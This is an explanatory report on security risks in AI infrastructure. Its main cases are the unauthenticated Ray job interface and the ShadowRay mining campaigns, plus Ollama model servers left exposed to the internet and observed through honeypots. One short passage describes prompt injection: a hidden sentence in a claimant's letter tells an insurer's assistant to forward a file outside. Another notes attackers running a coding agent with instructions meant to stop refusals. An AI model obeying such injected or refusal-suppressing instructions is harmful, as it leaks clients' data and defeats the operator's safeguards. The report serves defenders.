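# Attacks on AI infrastructure and the speed of technological change as organisational risks

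## What AI infrastructure consists of, and how change becomes a risk

AI infrastructure is the hardware, software and services on which organisations train, store and run AI models. It includes data centres and their graphics processors, software that divides work among many machines, servers that answer requests to a model, and storage for data and finished models. A model's behaviour, such as what it answers or refuses, is a separate matter. Much of the software is new. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, describes a class of network-facing programs that came into use within roughly two years, often used by individuals or small teams with little security expertise. Attackers have taken an interest in these programs, which change so quickly that precautions that worked at installation may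 not work a year later.

### One request through the stack

When a clerk at an insurance company asks the company's AI assistant about a claim, the question passes through several layers of infrastructure before an answer comes back. An attacker could gain something different at each layer.

The clerk sees only the application, an ordinary web program that checks who is asking, looks up the claim and combines the question and claim into one text for the model. An attacker who breaks into the application gets data, including claims, medical notes and past conversations. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider or a compromised component can try to affect it. In the application, these are the login page, the upload form and every other address that accepts requests from strangers. A weakness at such a point is a vulnerability. Once it is public, it usually has a CVE number,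 which identifies its entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The copy of the catalogue used in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), a study from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, held 418,263 records in early November 2026.

The application sends the text to an AI gateway, software that passes an organisation's requests to several model providers and holds the keys to all of them. A key is a long password that identifies the organisation to the provider, which then bills it. Keys are therefore the main target at this layer, since a thief can run models at the victim's expense until someone notices. Gateways also fetch things over the network on other people's behalf, so server-side request forgery is a concern. This is a flaw that lets an attacker make a server fetch addresses of the attacker's choosing, including internal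 ones that no outsider could reach directly. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 251 public vulnerabilities in 18 AI infrastructure projects and found 11 of this type across 7 of the projects. An attacker can also bypass the gateway's defences through a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they trust and install. As Yang and colleagues point out, malicious code in a widely used gateway library would sit in the path of every request.

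If the insurer runs its own model, the text next reaches a model server (or inference server), software that loads a trained model and answers requests over a network. A server that requires no password lets strangers use expensive computing for free. It may also let them copy or tamper with the model. Some tools also have a flaw that allows remote code execution, which means an outsider can run their own program on someone else's machine.

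Attackers commonly exploit the loading of models. Some model files contain stored program objects that the loading software rebuilds, and a crafted file can make the software run the attacker's code as it does so. LLaMA-Factory, a popular tool for adapting models, let users specify the location of a model add-on and loaded whatever was there without a safety check. Dong and colleagues looked for the same mistake elsewhere and found it in ms-swift, a similar project. ms-swift passed the location through a system command instead of a direct function call, so a search for matching code would have missed the flaw. Fixing one project did not fix the other, and the public description of the flaw gave attackers a good idea of where else to look.

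Much of what researchers know about attacks on these servers comes from honeypots, decoy systems put online to record what attackers do. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes one that imitated a range of AI services for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The researchers did not advertise it, yet the first probes came within hours, which shows how little protection an unpublished address gives. By the end, the decoy had recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, 71% of which sent only one request. One machine observed for eight weeks cannot show how common attacks are across the internet, and *InferD* does not claim that it can.

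The model server is usually backed by a cluster, a group of machines that scheduling software treats as one. The cluster runs programs that users submit, so an attacker who can submit one may not need to exploit any further flaw. The attacker gains computing time on many machines, along with any credentials and data in other users' jobs.

The arithmetic runs on graphics processors, chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel. They are expensive, and cloud companies rent the same machines to several customers. Tenant isolation keeps those customers' data and models separate. If it fails, one customer can read another's prompts or copy another's model out of memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding models in the memory of such chips, treats answering requests as a high-risk phase because a popular service spreads over rented chips and shared data centres, whereas training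 tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tight control.

The bottom layer holds the stored data and the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the training data or the machines used to train it. The weights contain the developer's whole investment in what *CloakLM* describes as "a compact, executable form". An attacker who can also write to the store could alter the weights so that the clerk's assistant gives the answers the attacker wants, while every layer above still works as designed.

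### Attacks on infrastructure and attacks on behaviour

The insurer's assistant can also fail without a break-in at any layer. A claimant might hide a sentence in a letter that tells the assistant to forward the file to an outside address. This is prompt injection, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. The survey distinguishes it from jailbreaking, which aims to make a model violate its safety policies.

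For an organisation, infrastructure flaws and model weaknesses differ in how they are found and fixed. A flaw in a model server affects particular versions of a program, which a scanner can look for and an update can fix. Yang and colleagues treat a model's resistance to manipulation as a statistical question of how often it gives way and under which disguises of the request, and no update resolves that in the same way. The two categories do overlap. An injected instruction can lead an assistant to fetch an internal address, which has the effect of server-side request forgery, and an attacker who breaks into the infrastructure can alter the weights to make the model misbehave. A workable test is how the attacker gets in. If it is through a server, a key, a chip or a software package, the attack is on infrastructure, as in the nine cases that follow.

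### How a sound practice stops protecting

Organisational risk is the chance of loss to an organisation from its technology and from how it makes decisions, staffs its teams, and buys and maintains its systems. Two insurers may run the same model server with the same flaw and bear quite different risks, because one has an engineer who reads security notices every morning and the other bought its server through a project team that has since dissolved. This definition is narrower than the usual one in management standards. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that this includes opportunities as well as harm.

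A practice is obsolete when it no longer protects an organisation, even if staff carry it out correctly, because an assumption behind it has stopped being true. One example is how long organisations keep logs, the records of who did what on a network. Many delete them after 90 days, assuming they will notice an intruder within that time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the summary of a year's investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days. By then, a company that followed its 90-day policy has deleted the logs it needs to find out how the intruder got in.

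Obsolescence does not excuse every security failure. Kutscher also holds that the vast majority of successful intrusions still stem from "fundamental human and systemic failures", and a company that kept no logs was negligent. But obsolescence and these failures overlap, because failing to re-examine an old rule is also a systemic failure.

Change makes practices obsolete in at least three ways. One is that organisations deploy systems faster than they secure them. Among the 688 AI infrastructure projects that Dong and colleagues gathered from the code-sharing site GitHub, 124 date from 2023, 142 from 2024, 262 from 2025 and 148 from the first three months of 2026. The sample comes from keyword searches, so it is incomplete, and projects since deleted by their owners would be missing from the early years, which may exaggerate the growth. Even so, security teams face a lot of new software.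 According to Yang and colleagues, established scanners largely lack the signatures to recognise AI components, and many projects label their releases with only a build number or a moving "latest" tag, so a scanner cannot tell whether the installed version is older than the repaired one. A company can therefore scan its network every week and still miss an open model server.

Attacks also become faster or easier to carry out. Criminal groups often divide the labour, with one breaking in and another doing the damage. By Kutscher's figures, the median time between break-in and hand-over fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Under the old interval, it was reasonable to leave a minor malware alert until the next morning. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a critique of European product-security law, reproduces a longer series. Among vulnerabilities that were eventually exploited,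 the median time from disclosure to first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. It grants that these data do not prove AI to be the cause, and Kutscher likewise declines to call 2025 the year in which AI caused the breaches. AI could also make it easier to exploit flaws for which a fix has been released. A fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, because that is where the repaired program differs from the old one. Turning the difference into a working attack used to take an expert days or weeks. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark, sets AI agents the same task with only the two finished programs, and an agent that succeeds reduces both the expertise and the time needed.

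Finally, people use a tool in a setting its designers excluded. AI serving software often assumes that the operator will provide a trusted network, an assumption that Hammouchi and Lenzini regard as the main reason so much of it is exposed to the internet. A research group can run such a program on a closed laboratory network for years without harm. If a colleague then moves it to a rented cloud machine with a public address and leaves every setting unchanged, the program loses the protection of the laboratory network, and anyone on the internet may be able to reach it.

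### Exposure to a single flaw

For one flaw on one system, a short formula captures the race between attacker and defender:

**exposure = max(0, time to patch − time to first attack)**

Both times are measured in days from disclosure, the day the flaw becomes public. Time to patch runs until the organisation has installed the fix on its own system, which can be long after the maker released it. Almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software, 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable, according to figures that *CyberBinGym* quotes. The exploit window is the time during which attackers can use a flaw against a given system, from the first attacks until the fix is installed there. Disclosure is a sensible starting point because it changes attackers' behaviour. Earlier research cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen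 Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that attacks become more frequent in the short run after a flaw is disclosed, and also after a patch is released.

A company that installs updates once a month might fix a particular flaw on day 30. If the first attack comes on day 40, the difference is −10, which the formula turns into zero, so the company was never exposed. If the first attack comes on day 5, the exposure is 25 days, even though the company fixed the flaw on the same day.

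A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before its maker has a fix for it. They usually use it before disclosure too, which makes the second term negative. If the first attack comes 10 days before disclosure, the exposure is 30 − (−10) = 40 days. Even if the company had installed a fix on the day of disclosure, 10 days of exposure would remain. Only measures that work without knowledge of the flaw can remove those days, such as keeping the server off the public internet or limiting what it can reach.

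The formula is hard to apply because the dates it needs are often missing or uncertain. Outsiders rarely know when an organisation installed a fix. The recorded date of the first attack is the date of the first evidence of one, so the true exposure may be longer than calculated. Makers' fixes are also hard to date. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could find a dated fix for only 590 of 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. The result measures the opportunity for attack, since a system may go through a long exploit window without anyone attacking it.

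Published averages are a poor substitute. Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploit at −7 days for 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier figures of 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024. These figures count from the release of a patch, so they do not fit the formula without adjustment. They also mix zero-days with later attacks, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy warn against. For example, if four flaws were first attacked 5 days after the patch and one was attacked 55 days before it, the mean would be −7 days, yet a company that patched within 5 days would have avoided attacks on four of the five.

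### Hardware and novelty in the risk standard

In February 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 23894, their guidance on managing AI risk. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an overview by the American standards institute ANSI, lists the guidance's seven sources of risk: complexity of environment, lack of transparency and explainability, level of automation, sources related to machine learning, system hardware issues, system life cycle issues, and technology readiness (how mature the technology is).

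*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022), by two German occupational-safety researchers, discusses nearly the same two headings at length. Under hardware, it describes faults such as short circuits, drifting clocks and memory cells flipped by radiation. Under maturity, it notes that new technology may contain unknown risks, and that people's awareness of risk tends to fade with mature technology, which is close to how a practice becomes obsolete. It covers attackers in a separate part of its scheme. ANSI's overview lists security among the objectives an organisation should pursue, but does not give it a heading among the sources of risk. A company could therefore address the hardware heading with a reliability test without checking who else can access the machine.

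The standard does allow for change. Its general principles, set out in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), include the point that risks can emerge, change or disappear as an organisation's circumstances do, and the warning that historical information about AI can be limited. To apply that to a particular server or key, someone has to know which assumption to watch. Each of the nine cases therefore has to answer four questions:

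1. What did the attackers attack, or what was at stake?
2. Which assumption did the organisation's practice rest on?
3. What change made that assumption false?
4. What did it cost to adapt, or what would it cost?

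## Ray: cluster software built for a trusted network

Ray is open-source software that lets a Python program run on many machines as though they were one. A developer marks the parts of a program that can run elsewhere, and Ray sends them to machines with free processors, passes data between them and reruns work that fails. AI teams use it to train, tune and serve models, the largest of which do not fit in one machine's memory. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of Ray's developer, Anyscale, says in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* that the aim is to "make distributed computing as straightforward as writing Python code". Oligo Security, an application-security firm, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the users, citing Anyscale.

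### A job interface without a login

One machine in a Ray cluster, the head node, coordinates the rest. It also hosts a job interface and a dashboard, a web page that shows what the cluster is doing. Users send commands to the job interface, the cluster runs them, and users can read the output. The commands do not have to involve AI. Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who sent them.

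The developers left the check out on purpose. Ray cannot distinguish a useful job from a hostile one, since both are code. Ray's *Security*, the project's guidance page, warns that Ray treats a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit (software that hides an intruder) alike. The developers therefore rely on protection outside the cluster. Whoever provides the machines must keep them on a closed network, and workloads that need protection from one another must run on separate clusters. This design is sensible where everyone who can reach the cluster is already allowed to run code on it, but it works only as long as the operator keeps the network closed.

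### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

Bishop Fox (2023), a security-testing firm, told Anyscale about the missing login on 28 August 2023. By the end of November, Anyscale had fixed four of the five flaws that researchers had reported in Ray but had declined to fix the missing login. In the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is labelled "Disputed", with a note that Anyscale considers the report irrelevant because the company does not intend Ray for use outside a strictly controlled network.

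Bishop Fox rated the flaw critical because a single request could give an outsider extensive access. By default, anyone who could reach the dashboard could run commands on every machine in the cluster and read the data stored there. The damage could spread further on Amazon's cloud, where Ray's machines received full rights over the customer's virtual machines and storage by default, and an intruder could try to take over those rights. Ray's documentation described an optional certificate check, but even with it switched on, anyone allowed to view the dashboard could also run code.

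Oligo's most damaging point is probably that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters, encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on all of the machine's network connections. Many ready-made installation templates did the same. A team could follow the instructions and still end up with an open job interface on the internet.

Anyscale defended Ray's design in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It argued that Ray is built to run code sent over the network, so someone who can already send the dashboard a job gains no extra power from a bug that also runs code. The company had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect the security of the surrounding network. The worry has some basis, since one leaked password would give access to every machine, and a simple login does not separate one user's jobs from another's.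 Oligo also reports that Anyscale held back because adding the check was complex and could break existing programs. Anyscale nevertheless accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future release, which it did almost two years later.

The argument about extra power holds for people the operator has already let in, but not when anyone can reach the cluster. The fear of false security justifies leaving out a login only if users without one take better care of their networks, and the attacks showed that many did not.

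### How the "disputed" label hid the flaw

The "disputed" label means only that someone contests the entry. The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, does not decide who is right. Oligo found that many scanners ignored disputed entries, and that in early 2024 OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, did not contain this one. A company could therefore scan its software every day without learning of the flaw.

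OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10, but its version list contains only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two releases in Bishop Fox's report. A scanner that relies on that list would not flag a later release whose job interface was just as open. Other sources recommended a fix that did not exist. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU87915 Missing Authorization in Ray* lists every version up to 2.8.1 and advises installing updates. Underhill (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, also recommended "updating to fixed versions", although the researchers whose findings the article reports had explained that there was no version to upgrade to. The software company Red Hat did not open its own record, *CVE-2023-48022 ray* (2025), until August 2025, and it left the field for a fixed version blank.

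NVD misclassifies the missing login as server-side request forgery, which is a separate Ray flaw with the next CVE number. The error may have begun with Bishop Fox, which swapped the two numbers in the first version of its post.

The exposure formula assumes that a patch will come. For Ray, a company waiting for a patch had nothing to install until Anyscale announced a login on 21 November 2025, 724 days after the catalogue entry appeared. The oldest intrusion Oligo found dates from 5 September 2023, 84 days before the entry. A cluster open to the internet throughout would have been exposed for 808 days, even if its operator had switched on the login the day it was announced. An operator who knew that the cluster needed a firewall rule could have ended the exposure at any time by adding one.

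### From one open cluster to a botnet

The first campaign, which Oligo named ShadowRay, ran from September 2023 to March 2024, according to MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods. The victims included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. Most already contained cryptocurrency miners, which use the machines to earn money for whoever installed them, or reverse shells, which let an intruder run commands remotely. Machines with graphics processors are valuable for mining, and Amazon charged up to $858,480 a year for one. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars, though the victims' losses may have been much smaller.

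The clusters also held keys to other systems, including production databases, OpenAI accounts, the payment service Stripe and the messaging service Slack. Some held keys to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which an attacker could have used to replace a company's published models and so reach its users. For most of these keys, Oligo shows only that intruders could have taken them, not that they did. The clearest evidence of theft is in the clusters' job histories, which record attackers repeatedly reading out password hashes (scrambled passwords that a thief can try to crack).

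In November 2025, Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported that a new group had been using the same opening, possibly since September 2024. The attackers sent a small test job to addresses across the internet. Any cluster that ran the job contacted a server they were watching, which showed them that the cluster was open. They then ran their program on every machine in the cluster through Ray's own scheduler, which is designed to do this, so they needed no further flaw.

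To avoid attention, the program used only about 60% of the processors and disguised itself as routine system software. It also shut down other gangs' miners. On some clusters, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while a miner was using them. Infected machines checked a code-sharing site every 15 minutes for a new version of the program.

The attackers used the compromised clusters for more than mining. They took the password to a production database from a job's settings, and through one server they could access 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. They also ran a denial-of-service tool, which overwhelms a website with connections. Its traffic went to a port that mining pools commonly use, so rival miners may have been among the targets. The attackers also found new victims by sending test jobs from infected clusters to other clusters. One compromised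 cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

Removing the attackers' accounts did little to stop them. GitLab, the code-sharing site they used at first, took down their files on 5 November, and by 10 November they were distributing the program from GitHub. GitHub blocked them a week later, but they were back within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz believe the attackers wrote some of their code with a language model, judging by explanatory comments left in it. That may have helped them adapt quickly, but they broke in using demonstrations others had already published.

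### How many servers were open

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with "the few thousand" at the time of the first campaign. The figure comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. It includes honeypots, which are decoy servers, and the researchers confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. They also describe the growth as tenfold, which is inconsistent with "the few thousand" because it would put the earlier number above 20,000. The first report may have contributed to the growth if it led other researchers to set up decoys.

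Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining*, a news report, gives a far lower figure of more than 5,000 exposed nodes infected by the campaign. Nodes are the individual machines in a cluster, so five clusters the size of the largest one Oligo described would reach that total. The report's opening summary doesn't explain how the nodes were counted, so the figure is weak evidence. Both numbers can be right, because the higher one counts addresses that looked like Ray from outside, while this one counts machines that ran the malware. Neither measures how many organisations had left a working job interface open.

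### A login, first optional and then by default

Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, can require a token, a long shared password, with every request. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, announced the feature for Anyscale as "opt-out", which would mean it was on by default. In fact, operators had to turn it on, and Ray's *Token Authentication*, a technical description of the feature, still gave the default as "disabled" in May 2026.

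Version 2.59 changed the default only for clusters on a single machine. Even there, an operator who starts a head node by hand without first creating a token gets a warning but an open cluster. In mid-November 2026, Ray's guide to the feature listed version 2.61 as the release that would extend the default to every cluster. Clusters that spread over many machines, which are the most valuable to a miner, are therefore the last to get the new default.

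According to the development version of Ray's guide, the change will require the same token on every machine in a cluster, in every program that connects to it and, by default, in the tools that collect performance figures. Anything without the token will fail to connect. Adding it is probably a modest job for a team that knows its clusters, but it is harder for a company whose clusters were set up by people who have since left.

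Ray's token never expires, everyone on the cluster shares it, and anyone who can read unencrypted traffic can copy it. Organisations that run Ray on Kubernetes can instead grant access to individual users, and Anyscale has added network rules and automatic certificates for such clusters. Ray's developers still present the token as an addition to a closed network, not a substitute for one.

Yet a closed network was not enough protection either. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes a critical flaw that affected developers who ran Ray on their own computers, where no outsider could connect directly. If a developer visited a malicious website in Firefox or Safari, the site could trick the browser into sending a job to Ray from the developer's own computer. Ray tried to refuse requests from browsers, but it recognised them by a label that the attacker could change. Version 2.52.0 fixed this.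 *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting ray package*, published by the security firm Snyk in February 2026, covers a related flaw. Ray's browser check did not cover deletion requests, so a web page could delete jobs or shut down a running model service, as Kodem's *CVE-2026-27482* explains. These flaws weaken Anyscale's original defence, because they affected people who had kept Ray off the internet as instructed.

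It is unclear whether attacks on Ray continued through 2026. Lumelsky and Elbaz described the campaign as active when they published, and no comparable report on Ray seems to have appeared since. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) examined attacks on exposed AI systems for Microsoft and again found stolen credentials and mining, but they single out an AI gateway, not Ray. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the attacks stopped, because the attackers had automated much of their work and clusters running older versions of Ray remain open to attack unless someone secures them.

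### Who is responsible for an insecure default

Ray's developers divide the duties between the people who write programs for Ray and the "platform providers" who supply the machines. In a small company these may be the same person, who may have no training in security. *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*, by the US think tank R Street Institute, makes a similar point about AI experts and calls security a shared responsibility, which leaves open who should act first. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute such exposure more to the software, which assumes a trusted network, than to careless operators. In *Securing the Ray clusters*, an undated thread on the project's forum, a user asked whether a built-in login was coming and was told there were probably no current plans for one.

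The vulnerability catalogue has not settled whether Ray's lack of a default login is a vulnerability. On 26 November 2025 the security firm VulnCheck registered a new entry because Ray 2.52.0 came with its login switched off. The entry lasted six days. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that it was not a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model", and that it conflicted with the older disputed entry. Under that reasoning, a vendor can keep an unsafe default out of the catalogue by excluding open networks from its model. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classed the first campaign as an AI incident because it had caused harm, regardless of the vendor's view of the flaw (*Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks*, 2024).

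Companies that host Ray for others may be best placed to fix the default, since they control the network and can protect many customers at once. Google Cloud warns its customers that Ray will run whatever code reaches it and offers ways to restrict access. Red Hat's AI platform, OpenShift AI 3.0, goes further by automatically applying network isolation and a login to every Ray cluster a customer creates. Neither measure helps teams that install Ray themselves on rented machines. After Oligo's first report, Anyscale offered such teams a tool that tests whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. According to *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, Plushcap's summary of Anyscale's post, the tool does not check what is running behind those ports.

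## Model servers left open to the internet

One interested employee can set up a model server on a single machine, whereas a Ray cluster spreads over many machines and usually takes planning. Ollama, the most common program for running a model server, is free and lets people run a model on their own hardware. Researchers have found exposed Ollama servers in more than a hundred countries. These servers respond to requests from anyone on the internet, and many of their owners probably don't know it.

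### From one laptop to a public address

A newly installed copy of Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that Ollama's documentation explains how to give other people access, such as a colleague who wants to try it. The user changes one setting, and the program listens on all of the machine's network connections. On a rented cloud machine with a public address, that can let in anyone on the internet, and Ollama does not ask them for a password.

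The person who changes the setting may not realise how widely it exposes the server. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to containers, which package a program with its own network settings and can open it to a wider network than the installer intended. Many of the cloud companies whose machines appear in *Ollama Drama* (2025), a study by Censys, which scans the whole internet, also publish tutorials that make it easy to run such models on their machines.

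LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) traces users' repeated requests for a built-in login through the project's public records. In September 2024, Ollama's founder turned down a login that a volunteer had written and instead suggested putting a proxy, a separate program that can check visitors, in front of Ollama. A collaborator closed another request in January 2025, explaining that outside projects add such functions. The developers have a point, since organisations use many different login systems and a proxy can work with most of them, but a proxy helps only operators who know that their server is public.

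### Counting from outside

A server is exposed if strangers can reach it, and open if it then does what they ask. Published counts often blur the two.

Hou and colleagues searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, for signs of 15 AI programs, such as a page title, a phrase in the server's reply or the usual port (the numbered entrance where a program receives connections). By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, 155,423 of them Ollama. To learn how many were open, they sent requests without a password to a sample of servers for 13 of the programs. Of the 384 Ollama servers, 309 (80%) answered, compared with only 10 of 362 for vLLM, another model server, and 2 of 381 for Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama.

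If the rate in each program's sample holds for all of that program's services, about 133,000 services, around two-fifths of the total, answered requests from strangers. About 94% of these were Ollama, so the study is much stronger evidence about Ollama than about AI software in general. Some services that answered may not allow full use of the model, since only 57% of the sampled Ollama servers responded to a request for text.

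*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a newer count by researchers at the privacy-software company Mysterium VPN. They found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the addresses at which a service takes requests. Only 2% of them, about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which makes visitors identify themselves before the web server sends anything. The other 98% is best read as an upper limit on the share open to strangers, because a service can show everyone its front page and then ask for a password, or accept a connection and then refuse any request without a key. Anyone could reach the Open WebUI pages in Hou and colleagues' sample, for example, but more than 99% of them gave a stranger nothing more.

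The two teams used different methods, so the lower total does not mean that the problem has shrunk since 2025. One scanner's count over time is a better guide to the trend. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) gives Censys's figures as 164,088 exposed servers in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%. An earlier preview, which Cybersecurity Dive covered, put the October figure at 183,000 and the early 2026 figure above 294,000. The two October figures differ by almost 19,000, but both versions show growth of roughly 60%, so the growth is more certain than the number of exposed servers.

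### Decoys, duplicates and servers that scans miss

Some of the machines in these counts are honeypots, which are decoys set up to attract attackers. Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts in a single day in September 2025, more than half of them in one Amazon network. Over 70% of the hosts in that network ran 49 or more services at once, while no host at the German provider Hetzner ran more than 26. Few real servers run 49 services, but a honeypot may imitate that many to attract all kinds of attackers. When Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, about 10,600 remained.

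Censys then put two harmless questions to the models on those hosts, and about 1,500 hosts, 7% of the number it started with, answered at least one. The number of usable servers was probably higher, because some may have been too slow to reply in time, but the raw count was clearly a poor measure of how many models a stranger could use.

Duplicates inflate the figures too. In Hou and colleagues' data, 6,206 entries under a single web domain came from two network addresses. Counts that run over many months could also list one computer several times, because home internet connections often change address. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once.

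Other errors make the counts too low. Hou and colleagues looked for Ollama on its usual port, but Censys found more than a quarter of its Ollama servers on other ports. Some owners may have changed the port in the hope of avoiding notice. A scan from outside also misses servers that are open only to a company's internal network, but an intruder who got into that network by another route could still use them.

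### Probing and break-ins

Most strangers who contact an AI server seem to be gathering information about it. Decoys run by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). Analysts judged that the main purpose was reconnaissance, and GreyNoise counted about 80,000 requests that mapped which models a server offered. Some visitors asked how many states there are in the United States, a question that raises no alarm but helps identify the model.

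*InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy, shows a similar pattern. Requests for the list of models or the front page made up 64% of its traffic. The decoy imitated 14 services, including Ollama, with prepared replies. It had no model and never ran anything a visitor sent. A separate firewall rule stopped it from contacting other machines, so attackers could not use it against anyone else.

Only three of the 2,342 addresses sent anything clearly designed to break in. Together they made 601 requests, about 2.5% of the total, each carrying a hidden program aimed at the imitation of LiteLLM, an AI gateway. On a real server, the program would have searched for keys to AI providers, cloud accounts, and payment and messaging services. Somebody was still developing it, because a second version with more search functions arrived three days after the first. The program would have returned what it found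 inside an ordinary-looking reply to the attacker's own request, so a company that watches only for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed the theft.

Because *InferD* runs nothing, it records attempts but not what happens after a successful one. It can also detect the use of fake keys meant to be stolen, but it recorded no such use because the researchers had not yet circulated the keys. A skilled attacker could have recognised the decoy by asking a question that requires reasoning, so the most capable groups may be missing from the data.

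*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes the later stages of attacks on decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama, the agent-building tool Langflow and several other programs. Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and read a gateway's master key from the running program's memory, where a search of the disk would not have found it. On one decoy, they hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of the coding assistant Claude Code, which an administrator might easily overlook. They had evidently studied the software they were attacking. The study is evidence of what attackers can do but not of how often they do it, because Wiz gives no totals and sells products against these attacks.

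The best count of real victims is for PoeLLM, a botnet (a group of hijacked machines under common control) that the network company Lumen had tracked since April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, most of the victims appeared to be running vulnerable versions of AI services such as LiteLLM and Ollama. The malware found its control server through four words in a poem on GitHub, which the operators changed 11 times. Infected machines mined cryptocurrency and searched for more victims. The malware most likely entered the LiteLLM servers through a flaw for which a fix had been available since April, but owners will not install fixes on servers they have forgotten.

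### What intruders want and what it costs the owner

The simplest thing an attacker can gain from an exposed server is free use of a model. Between March and May 2026, Zenity, an AI-security company, caught three operators using its decoy Ollama and LiteLLM servers to power their own tools. Two of the tools were automated systems for testing and attacking networks. The third was a coding agent with instructions meant to stop the model from refusing requests. On a real server, the owner would have paid for the electricity and processor time, and the model would have run more slowly for staff. If a server passes requests on to a commercial provider, the provider also bills the owner for them.

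Some thieves sell the access they gain. Techzine, a technology news site, describes a campaign in which linked groups find open AI servers, check that they work and make money from the access. Researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions from the campaign on their decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Resale can cost an owner far more than a single unauthorised user would, because the seller can supply many customers.

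Cryptocurrency mining takes up a server's processors, and the damage may continue after the miner is removed. Akamai, a content delivery company, examined a program that an attacker had placed on its decoy model server. The program could install a miner and also gave the attacker remote control with the same rights as Ollama. Deleting only the miner leaves that remote control in place, so the safe response is to rebuild the machine.

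Stolen keys are usually worse, since they can give access to other systems. The damage depends on what the server could read. After a break-in, the owner has to replace every key on the machine, including those the thief may never have noticed, and check each connected account for misuse.

An intruder may also want the owner's data, or control over what the model tells people. SentinelOne warns that if a company has connected its model to internal documents, a stranger can ask the model to summarise them. The insecurestack newsletter article *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* adds that anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can delete its models or create new ones and give them standing instructions. The owner would discover these changes only by checking.

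SentinelOne rates servers whose models can operate other software as the most serious danger, and found that over 48% of the Ollama hosts it studied advertised this ability. The figure probably overstates the danger, because it counts what the models support, and many owners may never have connected their model to any software.

### Hobby machines or company servers

SentinelOne's data give some support to the view that most of these servers belong to hobbyists and are therefore weak evidence about companies. By one classification, 56% of the Ollama hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. A second classification puts 32% on telecom and residential networks and 32% with the largest cloud companies. Between 16% and 19% fit no category, depending on the method.

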